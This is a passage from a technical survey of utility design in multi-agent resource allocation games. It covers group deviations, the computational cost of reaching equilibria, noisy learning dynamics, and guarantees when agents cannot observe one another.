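The groups must also be able to overlap. With fixed teams like those that Liu and colleagues study, the general guarantee is still one half. In the two-agent game, for example, the bad equilibrium returns if the agents are in different teams, even if both teams have other members. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same model, gives this as the reason for letting each agent belong to many groups. These groups link decisions in different parts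 of the system. But the guarantee then assumes that any k agents can coordinate, however far apart they are. If agents can communicate only with their neighbours, some of these groups can't form.

### The linear program for groups

For other welfare functions, Ferguson and colleagues extend the linear program for the price of anarchy. The program again uses θ(a, x, b), the total value of the resources used by a agents only in the equilibrium E, by x agents in both E and the best allocation O, and by b agents only in O. For each group size s from 1 to k, they average the equilibrium conditions over all groups of that size.

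Suppose a group of size s switches to its actions in O, and it contains α of the a agents and β of the b agents. The resource then has a + x + β − α users. The number of groups with this composition is

C(a, α) · C(b, β) · C(n−a−b, s−α−β),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Multiplying this number by w(a + x + β − α) and adding up over all α and β gives the resource's total welfare after the switch, summed over all groups of size s. Call this total T_s(a, x, b). The program for single agents then changes in only one place, where k conditions replace the single equilibrium condition:

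Σ [C(n, s)·w(a+x) − T_s(a, x, b)] · θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0 for every s from 1 to k.

The k-strong price of anarchy is again 1 divided by the maximum. For 20 agents, the program has 1,770 unknowns, and raising k by one adds only one constraint. In contrast, checking one allocation of one game against all groups of up to five agents could take more than a billion comparisons.

Adding up the conditions loses nothing, as in the program for single agents. Ferguson and colleagues again place resources on rings, but now use a separate ring for every order of the agents. All groups of the same size then face the same situation, so if their average gain is not positive, none of them gains.

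The program also covers increasing returns, where moves by groups can improve outcomes that no utility rule for single agents can. In an earlier example with w(j) = j², twenty agents stay on private resources worth 1 because none gains by moving alone to a common one. Two agents that move together produce 4 instead of 2, and the others then want to join them. Moving in pairs is not always enough. If the common resource is worth only ½, two agents produce 2 there, the same as before, so they may stay where they are. Welfare is then 20, although all twenty together could produce 200.

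### A better common objective for groups

Groups can also share an objective other than W. Ferguson and colleagues consider objectives of the form

U(a) = Σ v_r · u(|a|_r), summed over all resources r,

where the designer chooses u. For agents that move alone, the best choice is the Rosenthal potential of the best utility rule, which in a coverage game is Gairing's.

Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, give an interpretation of this objective that applies to any monotone submodular welfare. They value an action by what it would add, on average, if some of the other actions disappeared at random. They draw a probability p between 0 and 1 from a distribution with density e^p/(e − 1), then keep each other action with probability p. In a coverage game, an agent that shares a resource with one other agent adds something only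 if the other one disappears, which happens with average probability (e − 2)/(e − 1) ≈ 0.418. This is Gairing's f(2). The rule therefore rewards redundant coverage according to how likely it is to become useful after later moves.

Any allocation that is stable against groups is also stable against single agents. Groups that maximise the potential of Gairing's rule therefore reach at least 63% of the optimum, whatever their size. But this potential is a bad objective for very large groups. In the example with x and z, the potential is 1.5 when both agents share x and 1.49 at the best allocation, so even a group of both agents stays on x. If all agents can move together, W is the best objective because they can find its maximum directly.

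For group sizes k between 1 and n, Ferguson and colleagues use two linear programs. One constructs a function u with a known guarantee. The other gives an upper limit on the guarantee of any u, by allowing groups of different sizes to have different objectives. The two values are equal for k = 1 and k = n, and are often close for other k. In several of their examples, the constructed objective has a clearly better guarantee than W. In the shorter paper, Ferguson and colleagues conjecture that a single objective for all group sizes can reach the upper limit, but have not proved it.

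### What group decisions cost

In the simplest procedure, all groups of size k take turns choosing their best joint action, and they stop after a full round without a change. Ferguson and colleagues prove that with m actions per agent, this takes at most on the order of

m^n · (m/(m−1))^k

evaluations of the welfare. They point out that the extra factor for larger groups is small. With ten actions, each additional member multiplies the bound by only 1.11. But this says little about practical costs, because m^n is already the number of all possible allocations. A computer that could afford so many evaluations could find the optimum by checking every allocation. The work in a single round, as in the table above, is a better guide to what larger groups cost.

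Ferguson and colleagues also simulated groups of one to five agents that maximise W. Each problem had 25 agents and 100 resources, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each agent had between one and ten actions, and each action included each resource with probability 0.25. The welfare function, w(j) = j·e^(−j/5), rises up to five users and then falls because of congestion, so the welfare was not monotone.

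Across 100 runs, larger groups reached higher welfare for the same number of group moves, both early on and in the long run. However, small groups needed fewer evaluations of the welfare to reach moderate levels, while larger groups reached the highest levels much more regularly. A designer with little computing time might therefore start with single agents and use larger groups only once no single agent can improve the welfare.

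### Which objective to choose

If agents act alone from an arbitrary starting point and welfare is a sum over resources, a designed rule is safer because it has a better guarantee and needs no more information than marginal contributions do.

The common objective is better when the agents already have a good plan, for example one that a central computer made before they lost contact with it. Agents that maximise W or their marginal contributions will leave this plan only for a better one, whereas a rule that rewards sharing can draw them away from it. The common objective is also a good choice if a learning rule can lead the agents to the highest potential, or if large groups can coordinate.

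Agents that act alone have a reason to use the total welfare W instead of marginal contributions if they can observe W but do not know how it depends on their actions. Each agent can then try out actions and keep those that raise W, although it can see the effect of its own action only if the others do not change theirs.

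## Can agents reach a good equilibrium in reasonable time?

A price of anarchy of 0.63 is a guarantee for an algorithm only if the algorithm reaches an equilibrium. In a resource allocation game, agents that take turns making best responses always stop at a pure equilibrium, because every improving move raises Rosenthal's potential. But the potential may rise in a huge number of tiny steps. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* that reaching an equilibrium can take exponentially long, in which case the guarantee is irrelevant in practice.

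### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

The max-cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that the links between the sides have the highest possible total weight. An easier goal is a division that no single point can improve by changing sides. Even for this goal, no known algorithm always finishes in polynomial time.

This easier problem can be written as a coverage game. Each point is an agent, and each link of weight v becomes two resources, one red and one blue, each worth v. An agent must take either all the red resources of its links or all the blue ones. For each link, it receives v if the agent at the other end chose the other colour, and v · f(2) if both chose the same. If f(2) is below 1, an agent gains by switching exactly when the switch raises the total weight of the links between the two colours. The equilibria are therefore the divisions that no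 single point can improve by switching. This is true under marginal contribution, equal share and Gairing's rule, so choosing a better rule does not remove the difficulty.

Such problems belong to a class called PLS ("polynomial local search"). Three fast algorithms define a problem in PLS. One produces a starting solution, one computes the value of a solution, and one finds a better neighbouring solution or confirms that there is none. Roughgarden pictures the solutions as points in a graph, with an arrow for each improving move. Following the arrows always leads to a solution with no better neighbour, but the graph usually has exponentially many points.

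A problem is PLS-complete if it belongs to PLS and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Finding a division that cannot be improved by moving a single point is PLS-complete. The construction above shows that finding a pure equilibrium of a coverage game in which each agent has a short list of actions is also PLS-complete. The difficulty applies to every algorithm, so a central computer looking for an exact equilibrium would face it too.

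Agents can take a very long time to reach an equilibrium only if some resources are worth vastly more than others. If the weights in the max-cut game are whole numbers up to 100, each move raises the total weight between the colours by at least 1. That total can't exceed 100 times the number of links, so the agents make at most that many moves.

### Stopping close to an equilibrium

Agents can also avoid the problem by ignoring very small gains. Suppose they stop at an allocation a where no agent could gain more than δ by switching. The dual program from the section on linear programming still gives a guarantee. At the scale the design program uses for the credits,

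W(a) ≥ (W(a*) − nδ)/μ,

where a* is the best allocation, n is the number of agents and 1/μ is the price of anarchy.

Every move now raises the potential by more than δ, which limits the number of moves. With 100 agents and Gairing's rule, the credits for a resource add up to less than four times its value, so the potential never exceeds 4W(a*). If δ is W(a*)/10,000, the agents make at most 40,000 moves and are guaranteed at least 62.6% of the optimum instead of 63.2%. The designer needs only a rough estimate of the optimal welfare to choose δ. This limit on the number of moves doesn't contradict PLS-completeness, because the final allocation may be very different from an exact equilibrium.

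### When agents can swap one resource at a time

In the max-cut game, an agent has to exchange all its resources at once. Exact equilibria are much easier to reach if each agent's permitted sets are the bases of a matroid. These sets all have the same size, called the rank, and an agent can move between any two of them by exchanging one resource at a time, holding a permitted set at every step. "Any five items from this list" has this structure, as does any menu of single resources. A choice between resource 1 alone and resources 2 and 3 together does not, because the two sets differ in size.

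For such games, Paccagnan and Marden cite a theorem that best-response dynamics reaches an equilibrium within

n² · m · (largest rank)

rounds, where m is the number of resources and every agent moves once per round.

To prove this, we list all possible credits v_r · f(k) from lowest to highest. There are at most n · m of them. With a matroid, an agent's set is a best response if no single swap improves it, so only the order of the credits matters, and we can replace each credit by its position in the list without changing any best response. Every improving best response then raises the potential computed from these positions by at least 1. This potential has at most n · rank terms, one for each resource that each agent holds, and no term exceeds n · m. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound. The argument limits the number of individual improving moves, which is stronger than a limit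 on rounds.

The whole procedure is fast only if each best response is also easy to compute. In the data-caching study described earlier, a station finds its best response simply by sorting the items within reach by the credit they offer and keeping the top five.

The bound for that study is 50 million moves, but the agents needed far fewer. In 100,000 random networks with a popularity exponent of 0.7, they took an average of 5.6 rounds under equal share and 5.4 under Gairing's rule. The slowest run took 11 rounds, or 1,100 individual best responses. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* simulated ten vehicles with two possible targets each. The vehicles always settled within 20 individual best responses, or two rounds, compared with a bound of 1,100.

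### Learning instead of settling

As we have seen, the guarantees extend to coarse correlated equilibria, so they cover the long-run average welfare of agents that use no-regret algorithms, even if those agents never settle. In 2018, Paccagnan and Marden left open whether the guarantees extended this far, except for equal share, where an existing bound for coarse correlated equilibria matched their own.

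*Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* states the extension in one sentence and cites Chandan and colleagues, who explain that generalised smoothness holds for every allocation and therefore on average for a random one. They add that the agents' expected gains from committing to a fixed action only need to add up to zero or less, so one agent may have some regret if another would lose enough by committing.

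Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret algorithm. Each agent keeps a weight for every action, raises the weights of actions that would have done well in the last round, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and an agent has k actions, its expected regret per round after T rounds is at most about 2√(ln k / T). For example, if 100 agents have ten actions each and the optimal welfare is 50, their total regret per round after 15,000 rounds is at most 5% of the optimum. Under Gairing's rule, their average welfare is then at least 60% of the optimum.

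This is slow compared with the 11 rounds in the caching study, but it holds for every game of this size, including games in which best responses would take exponentially long. The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so the last allocation may be worse. If the agents must settle on one allocation, someone must measure W along the way and keep the best one.

### Welfare after a single round

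Konda and colleagues study agents that have time for only a few moves. The agents start out using no resources, and in each round every agent makes one best response. The guarantee is the lowest possible ratio of the final welfare to the optimal welfare.

No rule can guarantee more than half of the optimal welfare after one round in coverage games. In the two-agent game introduced at the beginning, agent 1 moves first and finds x and y equally good. If it takes x, the welfare at the end of the round is 1, whether or not agent 2 also takes x, while the optimum is 2. Gairing's rule leads agent 1 to switch to y, but only in the second round.

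The guarantees are better when diminishing returns are weaker. For welfare functions with curvature at most c, the best rule for one round guarantees 1 − c/2 of the optimal welfare. The common-interest utility guarantees 1/(1+c), and agents that use it for one round carry out the greedy algorithm. At c = 1/2, these two guarantees are 75% and 67%, while the best rule for equilibria guarantees 82%.

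Konda and colleagues also prove that neither one-round guarantee improves if the agents have any larger fixed number of rounds. The best rule for equilibria guarantees more at equilibrium than after a fixed number of rounds, so in the games where it does worst after those rounds, the agents have not yet reached an equilibrium.

A rule that is good at equilibrium can be very bad after one round. Suppose n agents move in turn, and each can take a common resource worth 1 or a private one. The i-th agent's private resource is worth f(i), and the agent would also receive f(i) as the i-th user of the common resource. All the agents may therefore take the common resource, for a welfare of 1. If only the last agent had taken it, the welfare would have been 1 + f(1) + … + f(n−1).

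This is essentially the worst case in coverage games when the credits never increase. With no limit on the number of agents, the one-round guarantee is

1/(1 + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + …).

Marginal contributions add up to 1, which gives one half. Gairing's credits have no finite sum, so the guarantee falls to zero. Between these two rules, Konda and colleagues derive the highest one-round guarantee for each price of anarchy:

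| Price of anarchy | Credits f(1), f(2), … | Guarantee after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1, 0, 0, … | 0.500 |
| 0.550 | 1, 0.182, 0, … | 0.458 |
| 0.600 | 1, 1/3, 0, … | 0.429 |
| 0.625 | 1, 2/5, 1/5, 0, … | 0.385 |
| 0.632 | 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180, … | 0 |

These rules also gave the best trade-off between the worst and the best equilibrium in the previous section. In both trade-offs, the best rules give the lowest credits that the chosen price of anarchy allows. The rule (1, 2/5, 1/5, 0, …) again has a guarantee less than one percentage point below Gairing's, and it avoids most of the loss on the other side of the trade-off.

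The one-round guarantee in the last row falls to zero only slowly as the number of agents grows, because Gairing's credits add up slowly. It is still about 0.21 for 100 agents and 0.10 for a million. In the game with the common resource and 100 agents, a second round raises the welfare to 92% of the optimum, because half of the agents leave for their private resources.

Konda and colleagues also simulated 100 random problems in which 20 sensors each chose between two pairs of neighbouring locations. After one round, the rule designed for one round performed best in the worst case. On average, this rule, the common-interest utility and the best rule for equilibria performed similarly, and welfare hardly changed after the second round.

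### When best responses never stop

Some games with submodular welfare have no pure equilibrium, so best responses may go on forever. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, proposed a way to evaluate such games. If a randomly chosen agent makes a best response at each step, the agents eventually enter a set of allocations that they never leave and in which they keep returning to every allocation. This set is a sink equilibrium, and its value is the long-run average welfare. In valid utility games with monotone welfare and n agents, this average is at least 1/(n+1) of the optimum, and it can be as low as about 1/n.

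The lower bound follows from Vetta's two conditions. When agent i makes a best response at allocation a, its new utility is at least what its optimal action a_i* would have added to the welfare. The new total welfare is at least this utility, because the agents' utilities are nonnegative and sum to at most the welfare. If we average over the agents and use submodularity as in Vetta's proof, the expected welfare after the move is at least (W(a*) − W(a))/n. In the long run, the average welfare S is the same before and after a move. So S is at least (W(a*) − S)/n, which gives S ≥ W(a*)/(n+1).

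The welfare in a sink can be a small fraction of the optimum. Suppose each of n agents can take a private resource worth 0.99 or compete for a prize worth 1. Each contestant names a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of contestants decides who gets the whole prize. A contestant that knows the others' numbers can always choose a number that wins. Since 1 is more than 0.99, every best response is to enter the contest and win. Once every agent has moved, all of them stay in the contest forever and the welfare is 1. With 100 agents, this is about 1% of the optimum.

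Yet every mixed or coarse correlated equilibrium of this game is almost optimal. Each agent can guarantee itself 0.99 by taking its private resource, so its expected utility must be at least 0.99 in equilibrium, and the utilities add up to the welfare. No-regret agents would therefore do very well in this game, even though best-responding agents do terribly.

In a resource allocation game where all agents use the same rule f, best responses can't lead to such a trap. They never lower the potential, so it must be constant within a sink, and every allocation there is a pure equilibrium. Traps can occur in designs without a potential, such as an equal split among agents of different strengths.

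### Log-linear learning

Agents that settle quickly may still settle on a poor equilibrium. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* compared three utilities in 1,000 random vehicle games at success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The common-interest utility had the lowest minimum welfare relative to the optimum, but the highest median and 25th percentile. An attractive option is therefore to keep common-interest or marginal-contribution utilities and give the agents a way to leave the occasional bad equilibrium.

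Log-linear learning does this by letting agents make mistakes. At each step, a randomly chosen agent picks action a_i with a probability proportional to

exp(γ · U_i(a_i, a_−i)).

Agents are more likely to choose actions with higher utility, and they make fewer mistakes when γ is higher. In a potential game, the long-run share of time the agents spend at allocation a is proportional to exp(γ · φ(a)), where φ is the potential. As γ grows, they spend almost all their time where the potential is highest. If each agent's utility is its marginal contribution, this is the allocation with the highest welfare. In the two-agent coverage game, the agents spend 98% of the time at the best allocation if γ = 5.

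The method can be extremely slow in larger games. The long-run average of the potential is within (ln N)/γ of its maximum, where N is the number of allocations. For 30 agents with ten actions each and marginal-contribution utilities, ln N is about 69, so guaranteeing 99% of the optimal welfare with this bound requires a γ of about 6,900 divided by that welfare. If the agents are at a poor equilibrium, and leaving it requires one of them to give up utility equal to 3% of the optimal welfare, the probability of this mistake is around e^(−207), and the agents would wait about 10^90 steps. A lower γ shortens the wait, but the agents then spend more time at bad allocations.

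No choice of γ can avoid this problem in every game. If the agents could always get close to the optimum in polynomial time, simulating them would give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

### Limiting the size of mistakes

Under log-linear learning, the agents keep returning to every allocation, including the worst. *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms* (Singh and Brown, 2026) allows only small mistakes. A randomly chosen agent picks among the actions whose utility is within β of its best response, each with positive probability. The conference version, *ABRA* (Singh and Brown, 2026), introduced a special case, the Approximate Best Response Algorithm, in which the agent plays an exact best response with probability p and otherwise picks another action within β.

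The theorems are about two agents with marginal-contribution utilities and monotone submodular welfare. Singh and Brown scale the welfare so that the optimum is 1. They prove that if the agents settle on one allocation, its welfare is more than ½ + β, where β is less than ½.

Let the best allocation be (o_1, o_2). Submodularity and monotonicity imply

1 = W(o_1, o_2) ≤ W(o_1, a_2) + W(a_1, o_2)

for every a_1 and a_2. At least one agent can therefore secure a welfare of ½ by playing its optimal action, no matter what the other does. If neither could, there would be an a_2 and an a_1 for which both terms on the right were below ½. Say this agent is agent 1. If the agents have settled on some other allocation (a_1, a_2), then o_1 must be more than β worse for agent 1 than a_1, since agent 1 would otherwise sometimes pick it. So W(a_1, a_2) is greater than W(o_1, a_2) + β, which is at least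 ½ + β.

The bound is strict even when β = 0, because agents that choose randomly between equally good actions eventually leave an equilibrium that depends on ties. A small positive β also removes some equilibria without ties. In the version of the two-agent game where y is worth 0.9 and agent 2 has a private resource worth 0.1, the bad equilibrium reaches 58% of the optimum, and either agent would lose about 5% of the optimum by leaving it. With β = 0.06, the agents will eventually leave it. At the best allocation, each agent would lose 47% of the optimum by switching, so the agents stay there once they reach it.

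The agents may also keep moving within a set of allocations forever. If the set does not contain the optimum, every allocation in it has a welfare above ½ − β/2, and at least one has a welfare above ½ + β. If the set contains the optimum, the welfare can fall lower, but never below ½ − 3β/2. The probabilities of the actions affect how often the agents visit each allocation, but not which allocations they keep visiting.

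Singh and Brown give an example with β = 0.2 in which the agents may settle on an allocation worth 0.71 or keep moving among allocations worth between 0.4 and 1. In the second case, they spend more time at the optimum when p is higher. If p is at least 0.3, long-run average welfare is above 0.7 in both cases.

They also tested two larger coverage games with nine resources and 50 actions per agent, using 5,000 random starts for each setting. The worst equilibria had similar welfare, 0.765 and 0.783. In the second game, an agent could leave the worst equilibrium for its optimal action with little loss of utility, and moderate noise led the agents to the optimum and kept them there until β exceeded about 0.1. In the first game, leaving meant a large loss of utility. A β large enough for the agents to escape also led them to visit many poor allocations, so the average welfare fell. Two games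 are too few to show how common either pattern is.

The proofs do not extend easily to more than two agents. Two agents can get from any allocation to any other in two moves, but a larger group may have to pass through many intermediate allocations, and Singh and Brown have not found useful bounds for that case. The theorems also do not bound how long the agents take to leave a bad equilibrium. A designer who doesn't know the optimal welfare can't say exactly how much welfare a given β guarantees, because β is a fraction of the optimum. If the two agents can tell each other which actions they have, they can check every pair and choose the best, which takes only 2,500 comparisons in the larger test games.

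## What happens when agents cannot observe one another?

An agent whose communication fails may undercount the users of the resources on its menu. Agents using the same resource may then disagree about how many agents are using it, and the guarantees of the previous sections no longer hold.

### Information graphs

An information graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from agent j to agent i if i can see what j does. Let M_i be the set of agents that agent i sees, including itself. In a resource allocation game, its utility becomes

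U_i(a) = Σ v_r · f_i(number of agents in M_i that pick r), summed over the resources r that agent i has picked.

Each agent treats the agents it can't see as absent, though the welfare still depends on what all the agents do. A designer could instead program agents to guess what the others are doing, but the results below use the simpler assumption.

In their work on networked resource allocation games, Singh and Brown distinguish two kinds of failure. A blind agent cannot see other agents, but they can see it, as if only its receiver had failed. An isolated agent can neither see other agents nor be seen by them. The remaining agents, which they call normal, see everyone except the isolated agents.

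Adding a third agent to the two-agent coverage game shows how a missing observation link leads to duplicated work. Agent 1 must take x or y, agent 2 can take x or nothing, and agent 3 must take x or z. Each resource is worth 1, and each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to welfare. If all the agents can observe one another, agents 1 and 3 never both take x in equilibrium, and welfare is at least 2 out of a possible 3.

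Suppose that agents 1 and 3 can't see each other. Both may take x, because each believes it is alone there and receives 1. Agent 2 sees them and does nothing. The welfare is 1, because agents 1 and 3 do the same job. If only agent 3 can't see agent 1, this allocation is not stable, because agent 1 still sees agent 3 on x and moves to y.

### Games that never settle

Rosenthal's argument that best responses end at a pure equilibrium requires every user of a resource to see the same number of users. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (Wesley and Brown, 2026) gives a coverage game where this argument fails. Agents A, B and C can each take a resource worth 1 or a resource worth 0.01, and each agent's utility is its marginal contribution. A sees only C, B sees only A, and C sees only B.

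Each agent wants to choose a different resource from the agent it watches. Three agents in a ring can't all do this when there are only two resources, so this game has no pure equilibrium. A game with four agents in a ring would have one, because neighbors could choose different resources.

A game without an equilibrium can still have high welfare. If A, B and C take turns making best responses, they keep moving forever, but both resources stay covered after the first round, which is the best possible result.

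Researchers have dealt with this problem in two ways. One is to assume that information never flows in a circle. The first agent then sees nobody and settles at once, the second sees at most the first, and so on. The other is to study only games that have at least one pure equilibrium. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* does this, as do Singh and Brown, so their guarantees don't cover other games. The restriction excludes no games in which every agent is blind, isolated or normal. The blind and isolated agents choose without regard to anyone, and the normal agents then all see the same counts, so they have a potential and therefore a pure equilibrium.

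### Agents that choose in order

The first approach leads to a version of the greedy algorithm in which agents choose one after another, and each picks the action that adds the most welfare given the earlier choices it can see. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (Gharesifard and Smith, 2017) studies this procedure for any monotone submodular welfare function.

If no agent sees any other, n agents are guaranteed only 1/n of the optimum. The welfare is at least what the best single agent achieves alone, and the optimum is at most n times that. If every agent sees all earlier choices, the guarantee is 1/2. Between these extremes, Gharesifard and Smith prove a guarantee of 1/(n − ω + 2), where ω is the size of the largest group in which each agent sees all earlier members.

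*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives tighter bounds. The guarantee lies between 1/(α* + 1) and 1/α*, where α* is a fractional version of α, the size of the largest group of agents with no link between any two of them. The value of α* is never smaller than α and is often the same.

The guarantee stays at 1/2 if the only missing link is between the last two agents, but falls to 1/3 if it is anywhere else. Suppose the three agents above choose in order, with agent 3 seeing only agent 2. Agent 1 takes x, and agent 2 sees this and stays idle. Agent 3 sees only that agent 2 is idle, so it may take x as well. Agent 2 has then given way to agent 1, and agent 3 has duplicated agent 1's work. If instead the last two agents can't see each other, they may duplicate each other's work, but no later agent gives way to them.

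Grimsman and colleagues also ask how to use a limited number of links. The best design nearly always divides the agents into equal groups, with full information inside each group and none between groups. With ten agents, 20 links are enough to form two groups of five, which guarantees 1/3. The best possible guarantee stays at 1/3 with up to 43 links and rises to 1/2 with 44 of the 45 possible links. Similarly, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) reports that some sparse networks match the guarantees of dense ones.

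Missing links also matter outside the worst case. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents that each chose one of three discs to cover part of a square, on 100 random information graphs. An upper bound that depends only on the graph predicted the covered area well, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

### Different pictures of the same allocation

Without a fixed order, agents can react to one another, and the guarantee depends on the equilibria. Vetta's proof of the one-half guarantee requires the utilities to add up to at most the welfare. This holds when all the agents calculate their utilities from the same information about the allocation, but agents with different information can all claim credit for the same contribution.

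*Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* puts agents in the same information group if they see one another and the same other agents. Within a group, the utilities still add up to at most the welfare. With τ groups, the total can be up to τ times the welfare, and the guarantee falls to 1/(1 + τ). Some utilities that meet both of Vetta's conditions perform this badly.

A few missing links can create many groups. For example, four agents might all see one another, except that agent 1 can't see agent 3, agent 2 can't see agent 1, and agent 3 can't see agent 4. Each agent then sees a different set of agents, so each forms its own group and the guarantee is 1/5.

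The paper proves a better bound for utilities that never rise when an agent sees more of the others. Marginal contributions have this property because diminishing returns make an action look less useful when the agent sees more of the others' work. The utilities of any group of agents who all see one another then add up to at most the welfare, even if some of the group also see agents outside it. If k such groups cover all the agents, the guarantee is at least 1/(1 + k). In the example, agents 1 and 4 see each other, as do agents 2 and 3, so k = 2 and the guarantee is at least 1/3.

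This bound does not account for one-way links. If each agent sees all earlier agents and no later ones, the bound gives only 1/(n+1), although the greedy procedure guarantees 1/2.

The paper also shows that no utilities can guarantee more than 1/α of the best possible total value when α agents have no links between them. Each agent may have to choose between a common resource and a private one of the same value. Because the agents can't coordinate, they may all take the common one and get the value of one resource instead of α.

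### A linear program for any network

These bounds leave gaps, and most concern utilities chosen in advance. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* and the later paper by Singh and Brown extend the linear program that gives exact guarantees for resource allocation games with full information.

Two agents are in the same class if they see the same agents and the same agents see them. If five agents all see one another, except that agent 4 can't see agent 5, then agents 1, 2 and 3 form one class, and agents 4 and 5 each form a separate class. Each class j has its own rule f_j.

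For each resource, the program counts how many members of class j use it only in the equilibrium (a_j), in both the equilibrium and the best allocation (x_j), or only in the best allocation (b_j). Let A be the total number of users in the equilibrium and B the total in the best allocation. Let A_j be the number of equilibrium users that class j can see. The design program is

minimise μ

subject to w(B) + Σ [a_j · f_j(A_j) − b_j · f_j(A_j + 1)] ≤ μ · w(A) for all counts,

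where the sum runs over the classes. The best guarantee is 1/μ. The welfare depends on the true number A, but the credits depend on A_j. As with full information, adding up the equilibrium conditions, here within each class, loses nothing.

The size of the program depends mostly on the number of classes. A class j with κ_j agents has 2κ_j² + 2 combinations, and the number of constraints is the product of these counts over all classes. For 15 agents in one class, this gives 452 constraints. If each of the 15 agents is in its own class, it gives more than a billion. A blind agent never sees anyone else on a resource, so it needs only the credit f(1). *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* can therefore treat all blind agents as one class, which makes the program smaller for networks with many of them.

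Singh and Brown use the design version for networks of blind, isolated and normal agents, where every rule has a pure equilibrium. On other networks, a rule could have a high guarantee even though many of its games have no equilibrium.

### What a missing link costs in coverage games

Singh and Brown prove that no rule can guarantee more than 1/2 of the optimal welfare in coverage games if even one agent can't see one other agent. Suppose agent 1 can't see agent 2, and agent 2 must take resource x. Agent 1 can take x or an unused resource of the same value. Because it can't see agent 2, it receives f(1) either way and may choose x, which halves the welfare they could have achieved.

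The corresponding constraint in the program is μ ≥ 1 + f(1), and f(1) must be at least 1. With full information, the constraint would be μ ≥ 1 + f(2), and the designer could lower f(2) to make agents leave crowded resources. But an agent that can't observe the other agent at a resource won't respond to f(2). The limit applies to large groups too, because the other agents in the worst game may have nothing useful to do. A group of 1,000 agents that could guarantee 63% with full information can guarantee at most 50% after losing one link.

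Removing more links may not lower the guarantee further. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contributions guarantee exactly 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair sees the other. Under this rule, an agent receives credit for a resource only if it sees no one else there. Two agents can't both believe they are alone on the same resource, since at least one of them sees the other. The total credit therefore never exceeds the welfare, and Vetta's proof applies again. The four-agent network above meets this condition, so its guarantee in coverage games is 1/2, compared with the general bounds of 1/5 and 1/3.

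If some pairs of agents have no link in either direction, several agents can each believe they are alone on a resource. The table shows what Singh and Brown prove for networks in which k agents are blind or isolated and at least two are normal.

| Agents without information | Guarantee of marginal contributions | Upper limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| k agents, at least one of them blind | 1/(1+k) | 1/(1+k) |
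| k agents, all isolated | 1/(2+k) | 1/(1+k) |

The earlier paper *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* found the guarantees of the marginal-contribution rule. The new result is the upper limit, which shows that no other rule has a better guarantee if at least one agent is blind.

The marginal contribution rule is not always the best when k agents are isolated. With one isolated agent and two normal ones, the constraints that matter in the design program are μ ≥ 3 − f(2) and μ ≥ 2 + f(2), where f is the rule for the normal agents and the guarantee is 1/μ. The marginal contribution rule sets f(2) = 0 and guarantees 1/3, but setting f(2) = ½ guarantees 2/5.

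### Ignoring everyone when returns increase

Singh and Brown prove that if returns increase, the best possible guarantee is n/w(n) on every network, the same as with full information. The rule that gives every user a credit of 1 still achieves this guarantee. Agents that follow this rule pick the most valuable set on their menu, so a pure equilibrium always exists and a communication failure does not change their choices.

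Information about other agents doesn't help because, in the worst case, nobody has joined the common resource yet. An agent that observes everyone knows it would be alone there, and one that can't observe the others assumes the same.

### Evidence from computation

Singh and Brown have no general formula for the best guarantee when returns diminish but each additional user still adds some value. They solved the linear program for w(j) = j^d with d between 0 and 1, mostly for 15 agents, some of them blind or isolated. The rule designed for full information usually had a guarantee close to that of the best rule for the network with blind or isolated agents. They conclude that a designer can use the full-information rule without knowing which links will fail.

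This conclusion is less safe for coverage games, where d = 0. Suppose one blind agent and two normal agents follow Gairing's rule, (1, 3/7, 2/7), and all three are on a resource worth 1. The blind agent could move to an unused resource worth 1, and one normal agent could move to another worth 2/7, but neither would gain by moving. The welfare is 1 when it could be 16/7, a ratio of 44%. In similar games with more agents, the ratio falls to about 39%, while marginal contributions still guarantee 50%. Gairing's rule guarantees 63% if every link works, so a designer must weigh this advantage against the greater loss if one agent goes blind. Singh and Brown's own results are consistent with this, since marginal contributions did better than the full-information rule at d = 0.25 and worse at d = 0.75.

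Singh and Brown note that when d = 0.75, the best guarantee stays above one half even if all the agents are blind, but this depends on the number of agents. When all are blind, the guarantee is w(n)/n, which is 51% for 15 agents but 32% for 100.

In all the examples studied, blind agents lowered the guarantee less than the same number of isolated agents did. This suggests that adding links never lowers the best guarantee, but no one has proved it.

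Wesley and Brown looked at typical performance instead. They generated 18,000 random coverage games with two to six agents, in which each agent picked one resource and used marginal contributions. With full information, best responses reached 98.5% of the optimum on average, and no equilibrium was below 51.5%. They then removed the links one at a time, which gave more than 270,000 games. In about 4% of these, the worst result was at most half of the optimum.

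Of the 77,364 games derived from starting games whose equilibria differed in welfare, about 6% had no pure equilibrium. This was more common when agents had more options, because their menus then overlapped more. Wesley and Brown report that best responses did better than the average equilibrium even with missing links. But they counted the average equilibrium's welfare as zero in games with no pure equilibrium, although agents in such games can still do well, as the ring of three agents shows. Their comparison therefore overstates the advantage of best responses when links are missing.

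## Does the method work for agents with aims or costs of their own?

Every guarantee so far assumes that agents maximise the utility the designer assigns to them. A correctly programmed drone does this, but people and firms also care about their own time, effort and money. An agent that learns by trial and error may maximise its reward only approximately.

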